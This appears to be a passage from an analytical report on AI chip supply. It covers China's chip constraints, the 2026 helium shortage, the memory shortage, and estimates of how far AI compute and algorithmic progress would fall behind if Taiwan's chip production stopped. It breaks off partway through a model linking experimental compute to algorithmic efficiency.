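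Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its own choice. Beijing, not American policy, kept the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips have nearly as much compute as all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Beijing may have refused them partly because it had learned not to rely on American supply, in which case the US controls are partly responsible for the refusal.

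The controls can't explain all of Huawei's growth either, because China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022. The controls gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, much as Japan's restrictions gave Korean chemical makers a better chance with Samsung. But the US controls also denied Huawei the tools and memory it needed to serve those customers. Without the controls, Chinese labs would probably have used fewer Huawei chips and had more compute.

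### What happens if the leader loses its chips

China's experience is a poor guide to a disruption that hits the leading labs, because Chinese labs have been following. A follower can learn from a leader's releases which methods work, avoid some of the failed experiments, and distill the finished model. If losing Taiwan's factories left American labs short of new chips, they would have no stronger model to copy, so they could not gain the three to six months that distillation may give Chinese labs. They would have to find the next improvement through their own experiments, which need compute. Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese labs would have less American work to learn from.

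Disrupting semiconductor chokepoints would also largely eliminate the ways around the controls, because smuggling and renting do not produce new chips, and even Huawei has relied on dies from TSMC.

American labs would have one big advantage over the Chinese labs, though, because they would start with a far larger installed stock of chips. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of that compute, so American labs could keep building models at the current level even if their stock stopped growing. The Chinese case doesn't show how quickly they could move beyond that level.

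## The 2026 helium shortage and other unplanned shocks to chipmaking

Chip factories have suddenly lost supplies several times in recent years, and the largest loss came in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply of helium, which chip factories use every day. By early December, there were no reports of an advanced chip factory cutting production for lack of helium.

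### What helium does in a chip factory

Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and reacts with almost nothing. Many chipmaking machines blow it between a wafer and its holder to carry heat away while they etch or coat the wafer. It also cools EUV machines, according to Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*. The president of Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a chip factory use helium and would all stop without it, as Cailian Press (2026) reported in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*.

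The substitutes for helium are poor. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better but burns. Neon is inert but conducts heat only about a third as well. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan said neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. His figure is probably much too high, but chipmakers couldn't switch anyway because neon is too scarce. The world makes over a hundred times as much helium. Chipmakers can redesign equipment to use less helium, but that takes time.

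High prices are also slow to bring out new supply, because most helium is a by-product of natural gas processing. A gas company won't process much more gas just to sell the helium in it. (Chipmakers had a similar problem with carbon dioxide. Mujtaba (2026), in *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply as South Korean Refineries Slash Output*, described a shortage of the high-purity gas after refineries short of crude oil cut production.)

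Taiwan was badly exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). An American energy official called helium a possible "single point of failure" (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

### How chipmakers kept their supply

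Stockpiles covered the first few months. SK Hynix told Reuters in March that it had enough helium in stock and several sources, and South Korea said its reserves would last through June. That was about four months' supply, but the shortage had lasted nine months by December, so stocks alone can't explain why the factories kept running.

Qatar's recovery came too late to explain it either. Iranian strikes had damaged the gas complex at Ras Laffan, where Qatar produces its helium, and Qatar said full recovery would take at least three years. Some production resumed in the second half of the year. At least 20 shipments of liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz between early September and 20 October (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*), but traffic remained far below its prewar level. The damaged gas units should restart by mid-2029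 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). One helium consultant said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait reopened, but that seems too optimistic given the damage.

Most of the replacement supply came from the United States, the world's largest producer. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more of their noble gases, including helium, from it than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Cailian Press reported that American helium exports had risen by 70 percent since the war began and that some suppliers were drawing on reserves in underground caverns. The US government could not add much from its own stockpile because it had finished selling those reserves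 to an industrial gas company in 2024.

Some of the extra helium for chipmakers must have come from other users' supply. Chipmakers used about 24 percent of the world's helium before the war, by one estimate. With 30 percent of the prewar supply gone and nothing to replace it, they could keep using that much only if everyone else's use fell from 76 percent of the prewar supply to 46 percent, a cut of 39 percent. That would be a serious problem for hospitals and laboratories, though some of them can recycle the helium in their machines. AI chips account for only part of the chip industry's helium use, so protecting only their production would require smaller cuts elsewhere.

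Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30 percent on average from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). Spot prices, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, had tripled by October (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*). They stood at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, still below an earlier peak of more than $2,000.

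Other governments made the shortage worse by keeping helium at home. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July, which suggested that it expected a long disruption (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). China imports much of the helium it uses (Li, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*, 2026), so its ban probably removed little from the world market. It had also begun to build a helium reserve (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). By October, Europe was struggling to secure its share (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026).

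The switch to American helium made Asian chipmakers newly dependent on the United States. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so an accident there while Qatari supply is still low could be worse than the original shock.

### Whether any advanced factory cut output

*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad helium-related disruptions by the end of July. In November, a chemist who follows helium supply told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Neither source rules out small, undisclosed production cuts.

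TSMC's results make a serious cut there very unlikely. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, up 41 percent on a year earlier and above its forecast of $44.6–45.8 billion (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Higher prices can raise revenue even while production falls, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). Part of the increase may have come from a shift to more expensive 2nm chips.

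TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell 1.3 percentage points from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 66.4 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to the growing share of 2nm chips. Even if more expensive helium had caused the whole decline, it would have cost TSMC about $600 million in a quarter when it earned a record profit. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company expected revenue to rise again in the fourth quarter, to between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion.

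Sales figures are a less reliable guide to output at Samsung and SK Hynix, because memory prices rose so steeply in 2026 that revenue could grow even if output fell. SK Hynix started volume production of HBM4 late because of data-signal problems in the chip, not a lack of helium.

The clearest sign of strain came from Polar, a smaller company that makes chips for power supplies and sensors rather than AI processors. It said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted Polar's allocation.

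### Why a cheap input is hard to lose

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published six weeks into the war, predicted that chip production would hold up even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It argued that AI chips are so profitable that their makers can pay almost any price for energy and materials.

Electricity is the best-documented example. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its power from gas, and the war had raised Asian gas prices by about 70 percent. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity. At the average industrial price, this cost about $3 billion, or slightly over 3 percent of TSMC's reported revenue of about $90 billion. Epoch AI puts the share at under 3 percent, and puts TSMC's operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) above 50 percent.

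If a company keeps its own prices fixed, the price of an input can rise this far before it wipes out operating profit:

largest price multiple = 1 + operating margin ÷ input's share of revenue

If TSMC has a margin of 50 percent and spends 3.3 percent of its revenue on electricity, electricity could become about 16 times as expensive before the margin disappeared. Epoch AI cites a forecast that European gas prices would almost quadruple if the strait stayed closed for a year. TSMC could also pass some of the cost on to Nvidia. In Epoch AI's illustration, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If electricity made up 3.3 percent of that $10,000, a tenfold rise in power prices would add about $3,000 to the cost of the GPU, which Nvidia could pay out of its $30,000 gross profit.

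Helium probably costs even less relative to revenue. The chip industry uses 24 percent of the roughly 6 billion cubic feet the world produces each year, which would cost about $1.7 billion at $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Even if TSMC had bought the industry's entire share, it would have spent less than 1 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its operating margin that quarter was 58.7 percent, so the price could have risen another sixtyfold before the company lost money.

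Governments could still have rationed power to protect households, cutting off even a factory that was willing to pay. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other businesses first, and Taiwan said a major gas producer had promised to meet its needs.

Epoch AI's forecast for chip factories has held up well. The strait stayed mostly closed through the summer, and TSMC still beat its own sales forecast. Epoch AI's explanation is harder to confirm because nobody has published data on which buyers gave up helium to others, and stockpiles and extra American exports also helped. Epoch AI said it was less sure about helium than about energy.

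Data centers have less protection. They use far more electricity than the factories that make their chips, and cloud companies have thinner margins than Nvidia or TSMC. Epoch AI thought that a rise of 10 to 20 percent in total costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia, though data centers already built would keep running.

### Neon in 2022 and the Taiwan earthquake in 2024

Chipmakers had been through a similar gas shortage four years earlier. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which even advanced factories use for many layers. Two Ukrainian companies, which Reuters estimated at the time made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, stopped production after Russia invaded in February 2022. Prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker halted production. Stocks covered the first months, Chinese and South Korean producers expanded,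 and factories learned to recycle more of the gas. Some buyers had already started looking for other suppliers when neon prices jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

On 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years led TSMC to evacuate some of its buildings. The company said that more than 70 percent of its equipment was running again within ten hours and that its EUV machines were undamaged. It had to scrap some wafers, and put its losses after insurance at about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

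The earthquake is weak evidence about a war, because the epicenter was off the east coast and TSMC's main factories are in the west. TSMC mostly had to restart and recalibrate working machines, and it could still receive parts and engineers from abroad. Taiwan's ports also stayed open during the helium shortage. A blockade could stop helium, gas for power stations, chemicals and spare parts all at once, and paying more for American helium would not help if ships could not deliver it.

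### The memory shortage

The worst chip shortage of 2026 began because AI companies wanted more memory than the world's factories could make, not because of a disaster. In October 2025, SK Hynix said customers had already reserved its entire output for 2026. Moving wafers to HBM made the shortage worse because each gigabyte of HBM takes up wafer area that could have made roughly three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

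Prices rose sharply, which helped AI companies get more of the supply. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. But high prices did little to increase total production in the short run, because a new memory factory takes years to build and equip.

TSMC had the same difficulty with processors. In June, Wei said that demand had outstripped the company's supply (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 and had nearly 25 construction projects under way (Wallstreetcn, *台积电法说会*, 2026). In October it announced another 3nm factory in Tainan, where it already makes 3nm chips. Although TSMC has plenty of money, experienced staff and willing suppliers, mass production is not due to begin until the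 first half of 2028, at least 14 months after the announcement. By contrast, Asian chipmakers had made the United States their main source of helium within five months of the outbreak of war.

Paying more got chipmakers the helium they needed, even though it could not quickly increase the supply, because they used only about a quarter of it and could outbid other buyers. AI companies can do the same with ordinary memory for a while, leaving less for phones and laptops. They have much less room to do it with HBM or advanced packaging, because AI chips already use more than 90 percent of both. One lab can outbid another for the remaining accelerators, but that doesn't give the labs as a group any more compute.

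If TSMC's factories closed, Nvidia could offer ten times the usual price for chips and still get only what Samsung, Intel and a few plants outside Taiwan could make.

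## How much computing power a loss of Taiwan's chip production would cost

If Taiwan stopped producing chips, AI developers would have to rely mostly on one TSMC factory in Arizona for the first year or two. By a rough calculation, after two years of this the world's AI compute would be 15 to 21 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The gap would keep widening until replacement factories opened.

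### Production outside Taiwan

In the first half of 2026, TSMC reportedly started nearly 150,000 wafers a month on its 3nm lines and 50,000 to 60,000 on its 2nm lines, according to TrendForce. Combined starts were on course to pass 260,000 a month by early in the fourth quarter. Almost all of this production is in Taiwan, and TSMC has little idle capacity, since its factories ran at 96.6 percent of capacity in the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026).

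TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024, according to a company statement quoted by SemiWiki. It makes 4nm-generation chips, one step behind 3nm. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives a rough, unofficial estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for its output. TSMC is installing equipment in a second Arizona factory and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. PolicyRisk lists the second factory's target as 50,000 wafers a month, 30,000 of them 3nm. A factory in Kumamoto, Japan, should start making 3nm chips in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

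The first Arizona factory could make a large amount of AI compute. A wafer holds about 60 dies as large as those in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and each accelerator uses two. If 50 of the 60 work, one wafer yields 25 accelerators. Each has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the wafer yields about 63 H100-equivalents. At 10,000 wafers a month, the factory could supply 7.6 million H100-equivalents a year, and at 30,000 it could supply 23 million, compared with the roughly 13 million that chip companies sold in 2025.

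This is an upper limit for each level of output, because it assumes that TSMC gives every Arizona wafer to AI, dropping its other customers there, and that somebody can package the chips. As of early 2026, Arizona's chips had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona too, but it was still applying for building permits as of a company statement quoted by SemiWiki.

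Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and HBM already limited AI chip production in 2025. Packaging would probably be the tightest limit in the first year. HBM comes mostly from South Korea and should be plentiful if Taiwan's packaging lines stop, unless the war also disrupts Korean factories or shipping. Intel and Amkor package chips outside Taiwan, and on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei welcomed Intel's EMIB-T as a way to relieve TSMC's own packaging lines. But a design made for CoWoS needs changes before Intel can package it, and Intel's and Amkor's lines are far smaller than TSMC's.

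Samsung and Intel could also make AI processors, but they don't publish their leading-edge capacity. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's, and some of it comes from older kinds of chips. Intel uses most of its advanced lines for its own processors. Both could keep making any AI chip already designed for their processes, but Nvidia's main accelerators and Google's TPUs are designed for TSMC's. Elon Musk's planned Terafab might eventually add capacity. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of it, but insists on running any factory it takes part in.

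Chinese factories would probably keep running, though Huawei makes only about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less sure that the United States would lose ground, because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have Intel and the factories in Arizona. The post argues that the balance depends on how quickly each country's production grows afterward.

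### Chips in the pipeline

When production stopped, some chips would already have left Taiwan but not yet been installed. If installation takes one or two quarters, these chips would add three to six months of normal growth to the computing power in use.

The true buffer may be smaller. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Large private stockpiles also seem unlikely, because Wei told analysts that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. TSMC itself held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but most of that is presumably in Taiwan.

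### How long replacement takes

The usual times for each step come mostly from Wei.

| Step | Usual time |
| --- | --- |
| Getting a chip to work on another company's process | Years |
| Building a new factory | Two to three years |
| Qualifying the lines and raising output once tools are installed | Up to a year, or longer for the most advanced chips |
| Choosing a new foundry and reaching volume production there | About five years |
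| Developing a new chip generation, building capacity and raising output | Five to seven years |

Moving a design to another foundry is slow because engineers lay out a chip according to one foundry's rules. These set, for example, how close together the wires can run and which ready-made circuit blocks are available. Engineers have to redo much of the layout for the new foundry and test it again. The foundry then makes a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and sends trial wafers through the factory. An advanced chip needs more than 1,000 steps, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), so each trial takes months. A serious fault in the trial chips means new masks and another trial. Even once the design works, many of the chips on each wafer may be defective at first. The new foundry would also have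 to free up production lines it had promised to other customers.

Where no suitable factory exists, a company would first have to build one. Construction takes two to three years and qualification up to another year, for a total of three or four years if the company can get the tools. ASML would face orders to replace machines that TSMC had bought over many years. According to an analyst on TSMC's July call, ASML has announced that it will expand EUV production for 2028. It could also redirect machines meant for Taiwan, where TSMC plans 13 new factories for advanced chips and packaging. Those machines would help rival foundries within a year or two, but only if those foundries had clean rooms ready.

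Skilled staff may be harder to replace than machines. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly comes from its engineers, and a small number of people hold some of the crucial knowledge. A blockade that lets engineers fly out would be much less damaging in the long run than a war that traps them. TSMC's Arizona factories would have an advantage because they already use its processes and have staff who know them. Customers whose chips TSMC makes there would also avoid redesigning them for another manufacturer's process.

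There are three main ways to replace Taiwan's output. TSMC's Arizona factories can contribute within months to a year. Samsung and Intel can probably contribute in about two years, once customers have adapted their designs. Factories that nobody has started building would take three or four years, possibly longer in a war. If TSMC's current plans succeed, about 30 percent of its 2nm and more advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. In July 2026, TSMC promised a further $100 billion for Arizona, enough for perhaps four or more factories, but gave no firm schedule.

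### Why estimates range from 20 months to 15 years

The forum post cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years." Wei's figure of about five years for moving to a new foundry falls between these forecasts.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Matching TSMC's technology is much easier than replacing its output. Samsung could make a chip as good as TSMC's on a single production line and still fall 200,000 wafers a month short. In twenty months, a rival could plausibly qualify a competitive process and start selling some AI chips made with it, but it could not rebuild Taiwan's volume, because building even one factory takes longer.

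The 15-year forecast assumes much greater destruction, with the world losing Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its engineers and makers of specialized materials, and having to spend trillions of dollars to rebuild it. For production to fall to the level of the early 2000s, factories in South Korea, the United States, Japan and China would also have to stop or nearly stop, since together they make far more than the world did then. That could happen only if they depended on Taiwanese materials that nobody else could supply. Some factories probably do at first, but chipmakers have found other sources of helium and hydrogen fluoride within months. Replacing a few materials might take years, but 15 years for the whole industry seems far too long. The forecast also covers microprocessors in general, whereas AI accelerators would get priority for the remaining production.

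Wei's five-year estimate applies to an ordinary customer choosing a new supplier in peacetime, with time to compare processes. He gave it when an analyst asked about competition from Samsung and Intel, so he had a reason to stress how hard it is to leave TSMC. An emergency would shorten some steps, because Nvidia would accept poor yields and high prices, but it would do little to speed up construction or the processing of trial wafers.

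Some replacement output of AI chips would probably arrive within a year, and much more within two to three. Matching what Taiwan produced at the time of the loss would probably take four years or more. Without the loss, normal growth would by then have raised output to many times that level.

### Losing chips or losing deliveries

The effect on compute depends on whether the disruption hits the installed stock or the deliveries. Let the stock be K at the start and grow by a factor g each year. If only a share s of normal deliveries arrives, then after t years:

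stock = K × (1 + s × (gᵗ − 1))

In 2025 the growth rate was g = 3. At that rate and without a disruption, the stock of installed chips grows from K to 3K after one year and 9K after two, so deliveries are 2K in the first year and 6K in the second. In the first scenario, a disaster destroys 90 percent of the installed chips but does not damage the factories. The stock drops to 0.1K, then grows by the usual deliveries to 2.1K after one year and 8.1K after two. Without the disaster, the stock would have reached 8.1K only five weeks earlier.

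If the installed chips survive but deliveries fall by 90 percent, the stock grows by 0.2K in the first year and 0.6K in the second, reaching 1.8K. With normal growth, the stock would have reached 1.8K about half a year after the start, so at the end of the second year the world would be about a year and a half behind.

More recent measurements show slightly slower growth. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and compute capacity grew 2.6 times over the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Sales had grown about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. The table compares growth of 3 and 2.5 times a year.

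| Yearly growth | Event | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | None | 3K | 9K |
| 3 times | 90% of stock lost | 2.1K (4 months behind) | 8.1K (5 weeks behind) |
| 3 times | Deliveries fall 90% | 1.2K (10 months behind) | 1.8K (about 1.5 years behind) |
| 2.5 times | None | 2.5K | 6.25K |
| 2.5 times | 90% of stock lost | 1.6K (6 months behind) | 5.35K (9 weeks behind) |
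| 2.5 times | Deliveries fall 90% | 1.15K (10 months behind) | 1.53K (about 1.5 years behind) |

Slower growth makes the effect of losing existing stock last longer, because new deliveries take longer to outweigh the loss. Slower growth hardly changes the effect of losing deliveries.

Losing the stock is still worse at first, because labs would have a tenth of their compute the day after the disaster, whereas a halt in deliveries would hardly affect them for months. After one doubling time, about nine months at the current growth rate, labs would have the same amount of compute in either case. After that, losing the deliveries is worse. A war over Taiwan mainly threatens deliveries, so its effect on AI would be easy to underestimate in the first few months.

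### A two-year estimate

Suppose Taiwan's production stops at the end of 2026. If the total computing power sold to date grew 2.5 times that year, it would stand at about 50 million H100-equivalents. Without the stoppage, the same growth rate would take it to 125 million by the end of 2027 and 312 million by the end of 2028. If the first Arizona factory supplies 7.6 to 23 million a year and nothing else replaces Taiwan's production, the total would instead reach 58 to 73 million after one year and 65 to 96 million after two. That would be seven to ten months behind normal growth after one year and 15 to 21 months behind after two.

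Deliveries in the first year would be 10 to 30 percent of normal, so a fall of 90 percent matches the low estimate for Arizona. In the second year, the same output would be only 4 to 12 percent of normal, because normal deliveries would have grown.

The world would be 13 to 19 months behind after two years if Arizona's second factory and the other foundries doubled this output in 2028, and up to two years behind if packaging outside Taiwan were negligible. Most of the uncertainty about the first two years therefore comes from packaging and the number of wafers Arizona can produce.

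In later years, the delay in computing power would depend on how long the growth of chip production was set back. If deliveries returned in 2029 to the level once planned for 2027 and then grew at the old rate, the delay would approach two years, or four years if that recovery took until 2031. Compute would catch up only if production grew faster than before or jumped back to its old path. Such a jump is very unlikely after a war that destroys the factories. It is possible after a blockade that leaves them intact, though even then TSMC would have lost about a year of expansion.

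### Chip failures and aging

These figures assume that chips last forever. Epoch AI's sales totals don't subtract failed or retired chips either, which makes little difference while the stock is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exact lifetimes are disputed.

Chip failures matter more once deliveries stop, but their effect is still small for the first two years. Suppose 10 percent of the chips in use at the start of each year fail by the end of it. With growth of 2.5 times a year and deliveries down 90 percent, the stock would reach 1.32 times its initial size after two years instead of 1.53 times. This would add slightly less than two months to the delay, because failures would also have slowed normal growth a little. If no new chips arrived, 81 percent of the stock would remain after two years and 59 percent after five, at the same failure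 rate.

The stock would also be young when the cutoff began, because at recent growth rates about 84 percent of all chips sold are less than two years old. In normal times, owners replace many working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. In a shortage, they would have no reason to do this. Data centers built for chips that never arrived would have spare power, so operators could keep old chips running as long as they could repair them.

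### Moving compute from customers to research

Labs could also protect their research by taking compute away from their customers. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A larger share had gone to research in 2024. Moving half of the serving compute to research would increase OpenAI's research compute by about half, and moving all of it would about double it.

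If compute normally grows 2.5 times a year, a doubling makes up for nine months without new chips, and a 50% increase makes up for about five. A lab can do this only once, so it would cover much of the loss in the first year but considerably less than half of a two-year delay. Anthropic had less to gain in 2025 because it spent most of its compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both companies' revenue has since grown very quickly, so customers may now take a larger share of compute.

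Labs can't redirect all of the compute that runs their models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and the labs may not control the chips used for this. In 2025, serving models through these clouds took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute. Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much compute to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI had for itself.

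The cost in revenue would be high. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May 2026, and its compute spending was set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, an annual rate of $24 billion. If Anthropic served half as much at the same prices, its annualized revenue would fall to about $22 billion, less than the cost of its compute alone.

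In practice it would lose much less than half, because every AI company would be short of compute, so prices would rise and a lab could drop the customers who paid least for each hour of chip time. The price of renting a GPU had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026 without any cutoff. A lab that couldn't expand would also save the money it had planned to spend on more chips. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and most of the increase was for growth. It reportedly rents mainly on long contracts, which would protect it from higher prices until they expired. The leading labs could therefore probably afford a moderate shift toward research for at least a year or two, but probably couldn't afford to give up customers entirely unless a government paid.

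The leading labs could also take compute from everyone else. Epoch AI's central estimates of the labs' compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they had about 6.1 million of the 12 to 16 million then running. Taking over all the rest would have multiplied their compute by 2 to 2.6, equal to nine to 13 months of growth. They could not plausibly rent all of it, because banks, advertisers and other AI companies would outbid them for some uses. A government could seize it, as happens in some simulations of an AI race.

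### Recession and lost investment

A war over Taiwan would also badly damage the world economy. Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan, *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's*, 2026). Greene is a diplomat with an interest in deterring a war, so his comparison is better read as a warning than an estimate.

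AI companies would enter such a crisis with little financial slack. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They increasingly have to borrow or draw on savings to keep growing, and both would be harder in a panic.

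While Taiwan's factories are closed, a shortage of money would add little to the delay in getting compute. If only a tenth of the usual number of chips were available, buyers could probably still afford all of them, even after cutting their budgets sharply. The recession would hurt the labs more directly by reducing what customers pay for AI, though losing customers would free compute for research.

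In a shorter or milder crisis that left most factories running, falling investment would reduce compute more than lost production would. For example, if a brief blockade caused a recession in which AI companies bought half as many chips as planned for a year, the world would end that year almost five months behind in compute, even if no factory had stopped. This assumes that compute would otherwise grow 2.5 times a year.

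Recessions can also reduce chip supply long after they end, because chipmakers invest years ahead of demand. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, when it doubted the AI boom would last, and Stratechery blames that caution for the chip shortage at the start of 2026. Wei said in January that the $52–56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Most of it was for 2028 and 2029. If a crisis in 2027 made TSMC and its rivals postpone new factories, the largest loss of deliveries might come in 2029 or 2030. Government subsidies could prevent some of this, but companies would be reluctant to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacement factories if they thought peace might soon let Taiwan's reopen.

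## How much AI progress depends on more chips

Losing Taiwan's factories would leave the world's AI compute 15 to 21 months behind after two years, by the estimate above. AI itself would fall perhaps seven to nine months behind if algorithmic progress continued at its usual rate, because better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips. But algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage could slow it too. The delay could then come close to the full 15 to 21 months.

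### Effective compute

Effective compute combines chips and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has tripled, and a lab with the same chips has three times the effective compute.

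The most familiar estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), is that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. The study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.4 times. Other estimates vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

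Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, a little slower than the tenfold growth that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates. If chip deliveries stopped and efficiency kept tripling, effective compute would still triple each year. But labs would have made those efficiency gains anyway, so to make up fully for the missing chips, efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year.

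Ordinary algorithmic progress does shorten the delay, though, because chips account for only part of each month's normal progress:

delay in years = ln(normal compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

In the two-year Taiwan estimate, normal compute is 3.3 to 4.8 times actual compute. The table shows the resulting delay if the shortage does not affect algorithmic progress.

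| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay in effective compute after two years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15–21 months |
| 2 times | 9–12 months |
| 3 times | 7–9 months |
| 6 times | 5–7 months |
| 10 times | 4–6 months |

### If experiments need compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens to AI capability if compute limits algorithmic progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

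Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. It also assumes that efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ describes how much extra experimental compute helps, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore:

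growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

By one estimate, λ ÷ β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so each doubling of efficiency requires slightly more than twice the experimental compute.

The time horizon grows when either training compute or efficiency grows. Let s be the strength of its response to effective compute. If labs expand training and experiments in proportion, then:

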